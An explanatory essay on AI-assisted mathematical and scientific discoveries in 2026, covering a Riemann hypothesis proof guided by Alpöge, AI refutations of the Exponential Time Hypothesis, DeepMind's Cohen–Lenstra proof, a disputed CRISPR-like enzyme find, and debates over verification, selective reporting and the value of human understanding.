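Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" problem. He writes that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", after which Claude "began to leave me in awe". They replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

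The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the guidance was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. The closest thing to a test came in August, when Anthropic asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, people offered little more than encouragement, and 650 ideas failed. Claude did improve a related bound, a result Anthropic called an unintended by-product. Alpöge and a colleague then worked out what the result meant and how it related to earlier work.

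Claude failed without a guide in August and succeeded with one in November, which supports Marcus's view. But by November there was also a new result to build on, and Anthropic's models may have improved. Alpöge's timeline of the advances begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov's method that nobody had in August. The guide's help may have been indispensable, or it may have brought the proof forward by a few months. Running the same model many times from the same starting point, with and without the guide's messages, would help show which.

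### Checking the proof and explaining it

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. The Waterloo mathematician Rubinstein ran a full check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files passed, and a second, independently written checking program accepted the 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on. That left only five short formal statements for a person to compare with the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version.

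Explaining the proof has been much harder. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Several people began to work on that within days:

| Account of the proof | Length | State in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof | 17 million lines | Complete, but no person has read it all |
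| Rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | About 300,000 lines of Lean | Complete, with a reading guide |
| Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems | 265 pages | Reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove outright |
| Jimmie Adriazola's reconstruction, which Claude drafted | 73 pages | Lists the steps it takes on trust |

In each of these efforts, people decided what kind of account they wanted and AI did much of the writing. AI can therefore help explain a result, though people still have to read the explanation to understand the theorem.

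AI also helped people check a rival proof by a human, Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. An experienced referee might have found that step, but probably not in days.

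### A refutation without a guide

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and the task is to determine whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. If an algorithm tries every setting, each extra switch doubles the work. Better algorithms lowered that factor, but each extra switch still multiplied the work by a fixed amount. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT has this limitation, and hundreds of later papers assumed they were right.

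On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm in which the average factor by which each switch (a true/false variable) multiplies the running time shrinks towards one as the puzzle grows. According to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), nobody will use it in practice, because it is faster than trying every setting only above 10^10,000 switches. 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, and that Anthropic credits the model in its paper with doing so without human intervention.

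Experts had already contributed through the model's training material and the existing literature, from which the paper lists 92 references, and Impagliazzo and Paturi had posed the question. But if the test is whether the result would have come without any specialist working on it that month, living experts added nothing to the central step. This case weakens the claim that good research directions have to come from a person, which the Riemann case alone might have supported.

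People did more of the work afterwards. AI models wrote the Lean version of Anthropic's proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Lean does not check that comparison, so the models' shared blind spots could affect it. OpenAI recruited three academics, who took no payment, to organise a human review of its result. Impagliazzo and Paturi are among the reviewers.

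Researchers came to understand this proof faster than the Riemann proof. Anthropic's paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts" on the preprint site Hexagon, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Someone who can simplify a proof has usually understood it, although Claude can also shorten proofs.

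### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, but this breaks down in some larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a number, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of the four factors splits further. Mathematicians measure this failure with an object called the class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistics for these groups across a family of such systems, the imaginary quadratic fields. One prediction is that the average number of elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1, is exactly 2, and that the same holds for every odd prime in place of five.

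Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the case of three in 1971. For five, nobody could show even that the average stayed finite. The best result, from 2000, was an upper bound of roughly X^(5/4) on the total over fields up to size X. Since the number of fields grows in proportion to X, the average could still have been as large as about X^(1/4), or 1,000 when X is a trillion.

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a 191-page proof that the average is 2. Two systems of AI agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked on it using an internal version of Gemini 4, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Cogentic also wrote the Lean version, which passed the checker. Carlo Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, guided the work and was the only human collaborator.

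Pagano's contribution is harder to assess than Alpöge's. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the papers credit Cogentic with generating the arguments. Pagano's guidance could have been anything from choosing the conjecture to steering the agents away from dead ends. Cogentic can also do research without a guide. On 25 November, Google posted six papers that Cogentic had produced with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). One gives a method for factoring whole numbers that improves on the best proven result since 1992.

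Choosing the problem took little judgement in any of these cases, because mathematicians had agreed decades ago that the questions mattered. Famous conjectures are codified in published lists, and anyone can type one into a prompt. The cases are therefore poor evidence about the skill of finding new questions, where the AI proposals in IdeaTaste did badly.

### Failures that nobody reports

Developers choose which results to announce. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October. The release would have looked the same whether OpenAI's systems had tried 1,000 problems and solved about 71% of them or tried 10,000 and solved 7%. A mathematician deciding whether to work on a problem or hand it to a machine needs to know the success rate.

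In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, also complains that announcements often leave out details, including the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help. He points to the First Proof project as an exception. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and experts refereed the answers from four AI systems. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The models were those available to the public in May 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. But ten problems are a small sample, and all were known to be within human reach.

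Outsiders can also set the target in advance, which prevents a company from choosing the question to suit its answer. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field that he knew from experience to be hard. He preferred a calculation because nobody can judge how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude met the challenge about a month later. However, a company that tried the challenge and failed would have had no reason to say so.

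Most of these accounts also come from AI developers. Alpöge works for Anthropic, whose model he praises, and the company published von Hippel's account on its site. Alpöge's account is more believable because he gave away credit he could have claimed, but it is still one person's recollection of a few intense weeks. The full records of his exchanges with Claude would be better evidence.

### An enzyme system that two groups found

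Mathematics also has an advantage over most sciences because a computer can confirm a proof. In biology, someone usually has to do a lab experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Together the agents worked nearly 20,000 hours, about what ten people work in a year. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

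*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026). This reply answers the suspicion of copying, but does not address how much people guided the search.

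If people steered the agents towards the right part of the databases, knowing where to look still had some value, though Anthropic's staff held that knowledge. If the agents found the system unaided, they needed no expert's unpublished knowledge. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the records of the search.

If the search was independent, science would have had the enzyme system by September 2026 even without the Copenhagen team. It would also have had it without Anthropic, once Copenhagen published. Human groups have often reached the same result at the same time, so simultaneous discovery is not new just because a machine is involved. But the machine does change how long a team can safely keep a finding to itself.

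A hypothetical team can publish a short paper now, worth 60 to its members' careers, or spend another year on a full paper worth 100. If a rival publishes first, the team gets nothing. With a 5% chance of that during the year, waiting is worth 95 on average, so the team should wait. If easy machine searches raise the chance to 50%, waiting is worth only 50, so the team should publish now. In this example, publishing now is better whenever the chance is above 40%.

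Rapid publication would benefit other scientists but could leave findings half explored. It is still unclear what the enzyme system does, and finding out takes experiments, so people who know the biology and can do lab work can contribute. Researchers who use a developer's model on unpublished work also have a new worry, because they have to rely on the developer's word about what happens to that work.

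### Finding a result and understanding it

Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis before November. Mathematicians wanted a proof because they expected it to require new ideas, and Williams notes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas they can use elsewhere. Understanding a result means knowing why it holds, which steps matter most and what would happen if a condition changed, and a Lean check doesn't provide that knowledge.

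Tao divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI speeds up the first two stages the most, so he expects a backlog of proofs at the later ones. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable.

In his account, written mathematics also passes on tacit knowledge. When an author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, writing frustrated notes on it, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. He worries that AI can remove these signs of difficulty and leave a proof that is easy to read but hard to learn from. That would weaken one way people become experts, as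 the loss of junior jobs does in other fields.

Many mathematicians and philosophers regard understanding as an aim of their subject. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and grasp, so that readers can see for themselves that a theorem is true without trusting anyone. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further and argues that a sound AI proof has value only insofar as it stimulates mathematicians to think. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in a comment quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). He argues that if mathematics is valuable partly for discovering what is true, people should welcome useful truths that a machine has found and confirmed.

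The claim that a proof nobody understands is worthless seems too strong. An engineer who relies on a theorem benefits if it is true, even if nobody can explain it. But Nguyen's reply doesn't refute the milder claim that understanding also has value, since people can want both truth and understanding.

Valuing understanding for its own sake doesn't show whether it speeds up later discoveries. Alpöge's years of study apparently helped him steer Claude, which is some evidence that it does. Tao adds that AI systems learnt from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries refining. That explains why past understanding was valuable, but a machine that can now refine theories itself may not need people to do it. On the other side, McBurnett reports that within ten days of the Riemann announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related number systems, assuming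 three published theorems. At that time mathematicians were still trying to work out why the original proof succeeded.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funders may stop paying for human understanding once machines can both produce and certify theorems. Funders who want results will still have a reason to pay for understanding if it speeds discovery. Otherwise, mathematicians will have to persuade them that it is worth funding for its own sake, as music is.

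### What conferences and hiring committees now reward

Until recently, a new theorem was a good sign that its author understood something, because finding one without understanding was so difficult. In an essay McBurnett quotes, Etingof and Gerovitch compare credit for theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, and gold stops working as money because anyone can make it.

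STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and in November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

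A video of an author explaining a theorem is a modest test of understanding, since it takes an afternoon to make and the author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. Its value may come mostly from the risk of embarrassment, because colleagues can watch the author struggle to explain a theorem published under his name.

Understanding is harder to fake under live questioning. Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own work. Committees would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on. With so few recent papers to read, a committee has time to ask what would break if an assumption failed or why an obvious shortcut doesn't work. Someone who has only read the proof will struggle with such questions, which a good candidate answers partly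 from tacit knowledge.

These rules make human understanding valuable to a researcher's career even where a machine could have found the theorem. As with radiologists' signatures, the demand comes partly from the institution rather than from any improvement in the result. The rules affect only who gets a conference place or a department post, while the number of posts depends on what universities and governments will fund.
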